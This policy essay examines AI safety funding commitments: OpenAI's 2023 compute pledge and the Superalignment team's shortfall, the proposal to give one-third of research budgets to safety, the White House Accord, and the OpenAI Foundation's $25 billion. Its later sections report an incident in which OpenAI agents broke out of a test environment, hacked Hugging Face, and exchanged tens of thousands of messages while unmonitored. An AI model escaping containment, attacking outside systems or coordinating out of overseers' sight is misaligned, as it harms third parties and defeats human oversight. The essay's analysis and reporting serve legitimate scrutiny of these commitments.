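Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra capacity, which they called "flex" compute. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some work, notably a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Neither OpenAI nor the two executives responded to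 Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs and others their equity, since OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares from former employees who criticized it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had never done this. Two people supported the account under their own names. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed."

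Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, and several sources said only he had the political capital to argue for it. But if the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI may never have built the pledge into its budget.

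None of these sources gave a figure for the compute the team received. In April 2026, the *New Yorker* put it at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. OpenAI's capacity probably averaged around 100,000 H100-equivalents while the team existed, so the team's share would have been 1,000 to 2,000. The earlier estimate of the pledge's base was about 53,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2023. The generous reading of the pledge required 20 percent of that, or 10,600, and the team would have received at most a fifth of this amount. The 5-percent-a-year reading required 2,650. The top of the team's range falls only slightly short of that, and the estimate of the base is rough enough that the team might have received that much.

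The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Less than ten days later, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee that would spend 90 days reviewing its processes and safeguards (Fortune, 2024). In the same post, it said it had begun training its next frontier model.

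There was a case for the reorganization. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them "cloistered," though Holmes thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote at the time that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities" and rigorous testing of each new model. Safety researchers who work next to the people training a model may well find problems sooner, but their experiments then share machines, data and code with everyone else's, which makes it much harder to tell how many chip-hours went to safety.

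Many of the people who could have used the compute left anyway. By August 2024, eight more researchers working on the safety of future AI systems had left, including John Schulman, another cofounder (Fortune, 2024). Reserving chips for safety does little good without researchers to run experiments on them.

### The pledge in 2024

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so. They asked what percentage of its compute was going to safety research only if the answer was no. OpenAI answered yes, so it did not have to give a number.

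NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that OpenAI would "continue to uphold" its promise and reproduced a post in which Altman repeated it, though the terms changed slightly with each restatement.

| | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023, first paragraph | 20% of compute secured to date | "This effort," after news of the team | Not given |
| OpenAI, July 2023, later passage | The same | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Four years |
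| Senators, July 2024 | 20% of OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not given |
| OpenAI's reply to the senators | At least 20% of the resources it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not given |

The senators had already left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023. In its reply, OpenAI restored a version of the limit with the words "had secured," but did not point out that the senators had described a much larger promise. Altman left the limit out again in his post. Anyone who read only the post would have wrongly believed that OpenAI had promised an ongoing share of its compute.

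OpenAI also wrote to the senators that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company." Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that, as far as he knew, everyone, including people inside OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. In a clarification, he accepted that the 2023 text promised compute for superintelligence alignment, not for one team. He still held that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by denying the team compute without any plan for when to provide it.

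The 2023 announcement supports his corrected position better than it supports OpenAI's. In it, OpenAI expected other teams to contribute, but described Superalignment's work as additional to existing efforts on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. The phrase "AI safety" in the reply to the senators could cover all of those efforts. OpenAI was already filtering harmful requests to its chatbot before the pledge, so it could meet part of the pledge by relabeling that work.

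### What the pledged amount comes to

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it had secured, so the table below uses the earlier estimates of mid-year capacity for each year's compute. Those estimates are based on assumptions about growth and on yearly power figures in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026).

In the third reading in the table, "secured" includes compute under contract. The amount OpenAI had under contract in July 2023 is not public, so the row is based on the assumptions that the contracts covered everything OpenAI would be running by the end of 2024, about 386,000 H100-equivalents, and that safety work received its share of the machines as they arrived.

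| | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity (H100-equivalents) | 53,000 | 200,000 | 820,000 | 3.5 million |
| 20 percent of July 2023 machines, every year (10,600) | 20% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0.30% |
| 5 percent of them, every year (2,650) | 5% | 1.3% | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| 20 percent of capacity under contract (up to 77,200) | 20% | 20% | 9.4% | 2.2% |

If the pledge had covered 20 percent of OpenAI's compute as it grew, it would have reached 700,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026. That is 66 times the 10,600 H100-equivalents that the pledge amounts to on the generous reading of how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

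The largest uncertainty is how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but it does not change the conclusion. If OpenAI already had all of its year-end machines in July, the base would be 103,000 and the pledged amount would be 20,600, or 0.59 percent of capacity in mid-2026.

OpenAI's spending provides a partly independent check on the table's percentages. As Epoch AI notes, OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all its compute that year. Running 10,600 H100-equivalents for a year takes about 93 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, within the range of rental prices Epoch AI uses, that costs $186 million. This would have been 2.7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, 1.1 percent in 2025 and about 0.4 percent of the $50 billion planned for 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures are close to those in the table, but the 2024 figure is only half as large, probably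 because OpenAI paid more than $2 an hour that year or had more compute than the power figures imply.

Growth on this scale would also let OpenAI deliver the pledged compute late, within a few days. Four years' use of 10,600 H100-equivalents comes to 42,400 machine-years, which OpenAI could supply in about four and a half days with 3.5 million H100-equivalents. On the smaller reading, it would take a little over one day. The 2023 announcement allows this because it sets no minimum for any year before the last. But late delivery would not have helped a researcher who needed the chips in early 2024 to test an idea, and OpenAI would have released any models in the meantime without the benefit of that work.

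### The deadline in July 2027

The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027. OpenAI appears not to have published how much compute it has counted toward the pledge, what work it counts, or what total the 20 percent is taken from. Its reply to the senators is still the fullest public statement, and the only quantity in it is the 20 percent.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of 20 percent figure. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused some frontier training and said new safety monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covered. OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors, so the overhead cannot be converted into a share of the company's total compute.

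On the generous reading, the 2023 pledge equals 0.30 percent of OpenAI's capacity in mid-2026. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, OpenAI would match the pledge by monitoring work that takes up 1.5 percent of its capacity. It quite possibly monitors far more than that. So if "AI safety across the company" includes monitoring, OpenAI may well be exceeding the yearly amount it promised by a wide margin.

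That would not settle whether OpenAI has kept the promise. The 2023 pledge was for research on how to align systems much smarter than people, which overlaps with monitoring today's agents for misbehavior but is different from it. To show that it had met this narrower commitment, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, in chips or chip-hours, and how many chip-hours it has used since then on superintelligence alignment. The 2023 figure is more than three years old, so disclosing it would probably help a competitor little.

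### What a better form could have fixed

When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, a fifth of its July 2023 compute was still about 6 percent of its capacity. The team could not get this amount even though it was large enough to matter and was a shrinking share of the company's capacity every month, so the pledge's fixed base doesn't explain what happened to the team. The fixed base became a problem later, when the pledged amount was so small relative to OpenAI's compute that keeping the promise would no longer be much evidence of the company's priorities.

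The missing schedule hurt the team. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, but the pledge ran for four years, so managers could refuse any particular request without clearly breaking the pledge. A quarterly minimum would have given Leike a number to cite in each budget meeting. It would also have made the shortfall visible by the end of 2023, while Superalignment still existed.

Naming a recipient would also have helped. If OpenAI had pledged the compute to a particular team, it would have had to say what happened to the compute when it dissolved that team. Instead, it could dissolve the team and continue to affirm the pledge. But a company should be able to reorganize its research, and OpenAI restructured its whole business in 2025. A pledge that names a recipient might therefore also name a successor, or require the company to move the allocation along with the work.

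A different base or schedule for the pledge would not have made up for the lack of disclosure. The public learned of the shortfall because people at OpenAI talked to a reporter at some risk to themselves. A running share of 20 percent would have been just as hard for outsiders to check, and even with a fixed number of chip-hours, they would have had to rely on the company's own records.

OpenAI faced no penalty beyond bad publicity and the loss of staff. It had made the pledge in a blog post that was also a recruitment notice. The executives who decided on compute requests also had to find chips for the company's other research and its products, and OpenAI had a strong financial reason to favor the products. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports the company's claim that more compute would have brought faster growth. According to figures OpenAI released with that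 claim, it earned roughly $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt of capacity in each year from 2023 to 2025.

At that average, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity corresponded to about $230 million of annual revenue in mid-2023 and about $4 billion at the end of 2025. These sums overstate what the company would have lost by giving the compute to safety, since it could have taken much of it from other research rather than from paying customers. But they suggest that a pledge of 20 percent of its compute as capacity grew would have become far more expensive to honor each year. OpenAI had already failed to deliver the less expensive pledge, which covered only the compute it had secured by 2023.

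## The call for one-third of AI research budgets

In October 2023, three months after OpenAI's pledge and a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, a group of prominent researchers released a paper urging companies and governments to put at least one-third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. This was more than OpenAI had offered. According to Mukherjee's *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, the authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and a Nobel laureate. The journal *Science* published a version with 25 authors on May 20, 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul.

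That version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), addresses the demand to "major tech companies and public funders" and describes one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities." Whether it is comparable depends on how the rest of the money is spent. If everything outside safety is capability research, safety gets 50 cents for each dollar spent on capabilities. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as adapting finished models for particular products.

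### Why they asked for so much

The paper's main figure for the neglect of safety is an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about it. If spending were proportional to publications, one-third would be 11 to 33 times safety's share at the time. But publication counts are a weak guide to what companies spend, since a short theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment on thousands of chips, and companies don't publish everything they do. Anthropic later disclosed that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, which suggests that the publication figure was too low for at least one lab, but not wildly so.

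Bengio and colleagues argue that safety needs its own money because it will not come as a by-product of better models. A company can make a more capable model by training a bigger one with more computing power, but they think that problems such as detecting a model's deception, or predicting how it will behave in a new situation, need dedicated research and perhaps breakthroughs. They also think that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They write that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time. Their case for spending more is that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of them, so further research has a good chance of making progress.

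Public funding was even further behind. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, put the annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, at $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. In the release, Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, said one-third "should be the minimum."

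These are good reasons to spend much more than 1 to 3 percent, but they don't show why the share should be one-third rather than a fifth or a half, and the paper includes no calculation that does. The figure is best read as a judgment that safety should be about as high a priority as capabilities.

### The case for a percentage

The case for demanding a share of the budget is stronger than the case for setting that share at one-third. According to the paper, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. Anyone who had negotiated a fixed sum in 2023 would have had to renegotiate it every year to keep up, each time with a richer company. Under a share, a company that wants to spend proportionally less on safety has to break its commitment openly instead of letting budget growth erode it.

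A share also treats large and small companies more evenly than a flat sum. For example, one lab might have a research budget of $30 billion and another $1 billion. If both give a third to safety, they keep $20 billion and $667 million for everything else, and the larger lab still has 30 times as much as the smaller one. If each instead pays a flat $333 million, the small lab gives up a third of its budget and the large one about 1 percent. The large lab then has more than 44 times as much left, so a flat sum would strengthen the biggest companies relative to smaller ones.

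Bengio and colleagues blame competition for much of the danger. Without better safety methods, they write, developers have to choose between building unsafe systems and falling behind rivals who accept more risk. Giving a fixed share of the research budget to safety delays every lab by about the same amount of time, whatever its size. If a lab's research budget triples every year and a third of it goes to safety, the lab reaches any given level of other research spending about four and a half months later than if it spent nothing on safety. If every lab does this, none loses its place, but a lab that does it alone falls four and a half months behind, which is a long time in this industry. The researchers addressed their demand to all the major companies but proposed no way for them to adopt it together.

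Giving safety a fixed share of the research budget only partly keeps it in step with capabilities, because the share follows spending and capabilities can improve even when spending doesn't grow. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling so fast that a lab with a flat research budget could still build a much stronger model than last year's, and its safety budget would not rise.

A further difficulty is that equal growth in the two budgets may not produce equal progress if, as the paper argues, capability research can turn money into progress by scaling up but safety research needs breakthroughs. A supporter could answer that the uncertainty of safety research is a reason to fund more attempts at once, and that the gap would be even wider without a fixed share. Both points support a large increase in safety funding, but neither shows that equal growth would let safety research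 keep pace with capability research.

### One-third of $1 billion and of $30 billion

A research budget that triples every year grows from $1 billion to $30 billion in just over three years, and one-third of it grows from $333 million to $10 billion. A $30 billion budget is plausible, since OpenAI's research and development expenses were already $19 billion in 2025.

The table below shows what those sums could buy if each safety employee costs $1 million a year and an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, the price in actual deals in October 2026.

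| | $1 billion budget | $30 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| One-third for safety | $333 million | $10 billion |
| Staff, at 45 percent of the money | 150 | 4,500 |
| H100s running all year, with the rest | 7,600 | 229,000 |
| H100s running all year, if the lab can hire only 1,000 people | – | 375,000 |

The smaller sum would pay for a large but recognizable research group. The larger sum is about one and a half times the FDA budget in the Oxford comparison. To spend it in the same way, a lab would need 4,500 safety staff, 180 times the number left on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company disbanded it. If the lab could hire only 1,000, each would have 375 chips running around the clock, compared with about 50 at the smaller lab.

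Most of the $10 billion would therefore have to go on computing, which some experiments could use. The midpoint estimate for the cost of OpenAI's most expensive training run of 2024 was about $390 million. The larger lab's safety budget would cover about 25 runs of that size, while the smaller lab's would not cover one. With the larger budget, a safety team could train full-scale models by different methods and compare how they behave, instead of hoping that results from small models carry over. People separately dispute whether there are enough good projects to absorb such sums, and the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment raises the same question.

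### What would count

Bengio and colleagues list nine areas of research that the money should support. Interpretability and tests of alignment are plainly safety research. Others overlap with work that companies do for commercial reasons, as these examples illustrate:

| Area in the paper | Commercial work that could count |
|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty | Training a chatbot to make fewer factual errors |
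| Robustness | Making a coding agent more reliable for customers |
| Inclusive AI development | Adapting a product to new countries |
| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Hacking tests that also guide training |
| Resilience | Developing cybersecurity tools for sale |

Suppose the $30 billion lab spends $1.5 billion on alignment and interpretability, $2.5 billion on accuracy and reliability, $3 billion on monitoring for misuse and $3 billion on cybersecurity products. The total is $10 billion, so the lab could announce that it had met the one-third target without running any new experiments. A rival that did the same work but counted only alignment and interpretability would report 5 percent. A percentage target has the advantage of letting outsiders compare companies of different sizes only if the companies count the same things.

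The paper justifies its broad definition of safety by arguing that present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions, so work on one helps with the other. A third of the budget is an enormous demand if only alignment counts, but possibly an easy one if reliability also counts, so the share and the definition have to be set together. Companies could report spending on each area separately, with a minimum for areas that bring in little revenue.

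The budget to which the one-third applies is just as poorly defined. For OpenAI in 2025, one-third of research and development expenses would have been $6.3 billion, while one-third of research compute would have been about $2.7 billion. A company with many businesses would also have to decide which of its research counts as AI research. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, use AI but have little to do with its most advanced models. A company could lower its target by $1 billion by moving $3 billion of engineering from its research budget to a product budget, and it would be more tempted to do so as its budget grew.

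The demand also has no start date, no accounting period and nobody to check compliance. The paper does call for whistleblower protections, government monitoring of supercomputer use and outside auditors with deep access to models. Any of these could help verify spending, but the authors propose them for finding dangerous capabilities and managing risk, and don't connect them to the one-third demand.

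### What a supporter could reply

A call to action in a short scientific paper can reasonably leave the terms to companies and regulators, but OpenAI's pledge shows how much a company can leave open when it sets its own terms.

Companies could also phase in the one-third share. Suppose a lab starts at 6 percent of a $1 billion budget and rises in equal steps to one-third over three years, while the budget triples annually. Its safety spending would rise from $60 million to about $450 million, then $2.2 billion, then $9 billion. The first increase is smaller than with an immediate jump to one-third, but safety spending still has to grow more than sevenfold in the first year and more than fourfold in each of the next two. Phasing in makes hiring and planning easier only if the lab takes longer to do it or its budget grows more slowly.

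Labs could reach one-third more easily if compute-heavy safety work counted toward it. If a lab monitored all its research at the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI has reported, monitoring would take a sixth of its research compute, which is half of the one-third. The objection to counting this compute is that it runs known safeguards, whereas the paper's argument is mainly about research into unsolved problems.

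Companies could also spend the money on outside researchers. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it, and companies could use the same tools. The rules would then have to specify whether a billion-dollar prize counts toward the target when the company announces it or only when somebody wins it.

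A lab can also reach one-third by spending less on everything else. If it can find only $3 billion of worthwhile safety research, it would have to hold the rest of its research budget to $6 billion. That turns a demand for safety funding into a limit on capability research. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might welcome the limit, but the authors don't present their demand as one.

### What companies and governments have adopted

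No major AI company or government appears to have adopted the one-third share. Companies have gone further with another of the paper's proposals, outside auditing. The paper called for regulators to require that auditors get access from the start of a model's development, but the auditing that companies accepted in 2026 is voluntary.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The two-page document has four layers of safeguards: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super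 Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

On December 3, the signatories set deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

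As reported, neither the four layers nor the December commitments specify a sum of money, a share of compute or a number of staff, so the Accord appears to contain no safety resource target. A company could meet the commitment to have an internal team with either five people or 500. A team of 50 would cost $50 million at $1 million per person, or 0.17 percent of a $30 billion research budget. One-third of that budget would be $10 billion, 200 times as much.

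Mascellino describes the auditors' task as assessing whether the controls work. This is arguably more useful than knowing what they cost, since a well-designed control could work on a small budget and an expensive one could fail. But the controls cover the monitoring of models during training and deployment, so passing an audit would not show that a company was funding research on problems its current controls cannot handle.

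Public concern has not led to a numerical target either. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The signatories have agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, so they could still add a minimum for staff or compute. Even a requirement to report both to the auditor would give an outsider figures to check.

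## The OpenAI Foundation's 25 billion dollars: a fixed sum set during a reorganization

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit committed $25 billion to two causes, one of which includes AI safety. Neither the researchers' one-third nor OpenAI's 2023 pledge had included a dollar figure. OpenAI had just completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and held about 26 percent of its equity afterward.

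### What the money is for

Taylor (2025) announced the commitment in *Built to benefit everyone* as chair of OpenAI's board. Part of the money is for health, starting with open datasets and funding for scientists. The rest is for "AI resilience," which Taylor describes as practical technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects internet users. Taylor did not divide the $25 billion between the two causes or set a deadline. Zaremba, the cofounder who now runs the resilience program, gives the period only as "the years ahead" in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

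Resilience is broader than safety research. According to the newsletter Sources, the program will start with four areas, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. Blockchain News, a trade site, also lists the effects of AI on young people, and reports that the model safety grants support work on alignment and on tests for models. Better defenses against hackers and engineered viruses would limit the damage from a misused model, but they wouldn't make the model less likely to deceive its users. If half of the $25 billion went to resilience, split evenly among the four areas, model safety would get about $3.1 billion. The Foundation could give model safety a tenth of that amount, or five times as much, and still keep its promise.

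### Grants so far

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In March 2026, it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026).

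That is at most 4 percent of the $25 billion. The true figure is lower because the $1 billion also covers programs outside the two causes, such as the $50 million for 163 community nonprofits that the Foundation announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026). If the Foundation kept approving grants at this rate and all of them counted toward the $25 billion, it would need almost 17 years to commit it all.

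Health has the largest grants on record. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April 2026, beginning with Alzheimer's disease, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding for scientific datasets in September. For resilience, the only published total appears to be the $130 million that Blockchain News gives for the program's launch, which deserves some caution because it comes from a single trade site. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, which is slightly more than the reported total for the resilience launch.

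The full $25 billion looks better by the same measure, but it is shrinking relative to OpenAI's compute spending. It was about one and a half times what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025 and is half of what the company plans to spend in 2026. If compute spending tripled again in 2027, $25 billion would cover two months of it. Comparing a one-time total with yearly spending also makes the commitment look larger than it is. Spread over ten years, it comes to $2.5 billion a year for health and resilience together, or 5 percent of the 2026 compute budget.

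### A fixed sum backed by a growing stake

The Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. The $25 billion depends on its stake in OpenAI, which Taylor valued at about $130 billion in October 2025. Two months later, the stake was worth $167 billion, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the breakdown as $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who think the restructuring was a major loss for the public, gives an estimate of close to $200 billion by September 2026 in its compliance review.

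| | Value of the stake | $25 billion as a share of it | The same starting share in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $130 billion | 19% | $25 billion |
| December 2025 | $167 billion | 15% | $32 billion |
| September 2026 | about $200 billion | 12.5% | $38 billion |

The October value leaves out the rights to further shares, so the table somewhat overstates the growth. Still, a commitment of "19 percent of our stake" would have grown by roughly $13 billion in under a year, and the Foundation could have afforded it with little trouble because its stake had grown at the same rate. The OpenAI Foundation calls the $25 billion an "initial" commitment, so it may intend to raise the sum, but it has not promised to.

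US law already requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not bind it, but Not For Private Gain uses the rule as a benchmark. On a stake of $200 billion, 5 percent is $10 billion a year, and at that rate the Foundation would spend the $25 billion in two and a half years. It planned to spend a tenth of that annual amount, $1 billion, in its first year. A fair defense of the slower pace is that the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and may waste money if it hurries. But Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, grants that arrive in the 2030s will come too late for much of the work.

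Some critics also dispute whether the $25 billion is a gain. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit previously held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. If "the bulk" means at least half, the nonprofit gave up at least $120 billion of value, almost five times the commitment. However, the old profit interests would have paid out mostly if OpenAI became enormously profitable, whereas a charity can sell shares. Even *Not For Private Gain* lists being able to spend sooner as a benefit of the new structure.

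### Smaller sums for outside researchers

The sums that reach outside safety researchers are usually far smaller. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

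Both are sums for named work, but not every dollar figure means cash. In September, OpenAI the company committed $1 billion to cyberdefense in the form of AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Scientific American reports that in an earlier round of biosecurity grants, OpenAI committed $1 million in total and offered each recipient up to another $1 million in credits for using its models. With five recipients, the credits could be worth five times the cash. OpenAI sets the price of its own products, and when that price is above cost, it spends less than the credits' stated value. A target in dollars should therefore specify how much is money the recipient can spend anywhere.

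### Why someone might prefer a sum

The Foundation's commitment is a fixed sum, and the Foundation publishes its grants and files tax returns, so outsiders can add up what it has paid and compare the total with $25 billion. They still cannot do this for OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, more than three years after the company made it.

A funder can also pay a sum to a named recipient outside the company. When OpenAI's managers turned down its own safety team's requests for chips, the team had no one else to ask. Redwood Research doesn't depend on OpenAI in this way because it has a different funder. That independence proved useful after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood and the evaluator METR then published an investigation of how the agents had behaved. An internal team on a quarterly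 compute allowance would have been in a much more awkward position to publish one.

The OpenAI Foundation is less independent of an AI company than Redwood's funder is. Its money is legally separate from OpenAI's, but in September 2026 all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have bought itself. Its example is RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The Foundation signed up as a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed directly as companies. Money held outside a company adds less to safety if the company cuts its own spending in response.

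A third advantage is that a fixed sum does not fall with revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside news that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion through November and that the quarter was running almost 20 percent below the company's projections. The $25 billion did not change, whereas a safety budget tied to revenue would presumably have missed its plan by a similar margin.

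The fixed sum is safe from a slump once grantees have the cash, but only partly safe while it remains a promise to pay out of OpenAI's own shares. On paper, the Foundation's stake could lose 85 percent of its end-2025 value and still cover the commitment. But if OpenAI's value collapsed, the Foundation would have to sell shares when buyers were scarce. Other safety funders have a related problem, since Stan reports that the next wave of their money is on hold until AI companies list on the stock market.

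### Can safety researchers use more?

Supporters of fixed sums also argue that a shortage of good people and ideas limits safety work more than a shortage of money does. If so, a budget that triples every year would mostly go to waste, and a generous fixed sum would do nearly as much good. This view was reasonable when researchers wrote their own code and ran a few experiments at a time. It is harder to defend in 2026, because AI agents let each person use much more compute.

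OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, or 60% of the $1 million the earlier example allowed for employing a safety researcher. At this rate, a team of about 25 people, the size of what remained of Superalignment in 2024, would use $15 million a year. Redwood's $36 million grant would cover a year of AI use for 60 researchers if Redwood paid list prices and spent none of the grant on salaries.

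These amounts are still small next to the largest targets. At $600,000 each, agents for the 1,000 safety staff in the earlier $30 billion example would cost $600 million, out of a $10 billion safety budget. If their use kept doubling about every month, as OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents recently has, four doublings would raise that cost to $9.6 billion, nearly the whole budget. Growth that fast can't last long, and falling prices will offset some of it, but the number of staff no longer firmly limits what a safety team can spend.

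Spending money on agents does not always produce research. In the same OpenAI report, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models. The report covers OpenAI's researchers in general, and safety work may be better or worse suited to agents than the average. Agents seem well suited to reading transcripts for signs of misconduct, but probably not to deciding what would count as evidence that a model is honest. A shortage of ideas would show up in the second kind of work.

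The Hugging Face incident supports both sides of the argument. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, far more than a small team could read promptly. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it acknowledged that they did not run on these tests. Running them would have been an obvious use for more safety compute and required no new idea. Yet Not For Private Gain also recounts that an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in May without understanding what it meant, and that in late June staff who had linked suspicious activity to the tests advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. More compute would not have corrected either judgment.

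The Foundation's own record is some evidence of a bottleneck in grantmaking rather than research. It approved $1 billion in eight months with a new staff and no chief executive, so its pace is weak evidence of how many good projects exist. Outside groups could also spend money on renting chips, which requires few extra people. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, $1 billion would rent about 42,000 H100s for a year. That is 2.4 percent of what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025, but far more than an outside safety group could rent with a $36 million grant.

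The shortage of people and ideas is therefore a decent argument for setting a fixed sum for work that depends on a few experts' judgment, but a poor argument for setting one for monitoring and large experiments.

### What the attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charities and their assets, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. Both states used that leverage to obtain commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fuller of the two published records. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists mostly the same terms.

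The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, remains a committee of the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The company must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year.

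None of these commitments sets a target for safety resources. The California agreement's numbers cover matters such as 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and one more director who serves only the nonprofit. The agreement does not set a sum for safety, a share of compute or a minimum number of staff. It also does not mention the $25 billion or the 2023 compute pledge, and one of its last clauses rules out any other binding understandings on the same subject. California therefore probably could not use this agreement to enforce either promise, although it keeps its general powers over charities.

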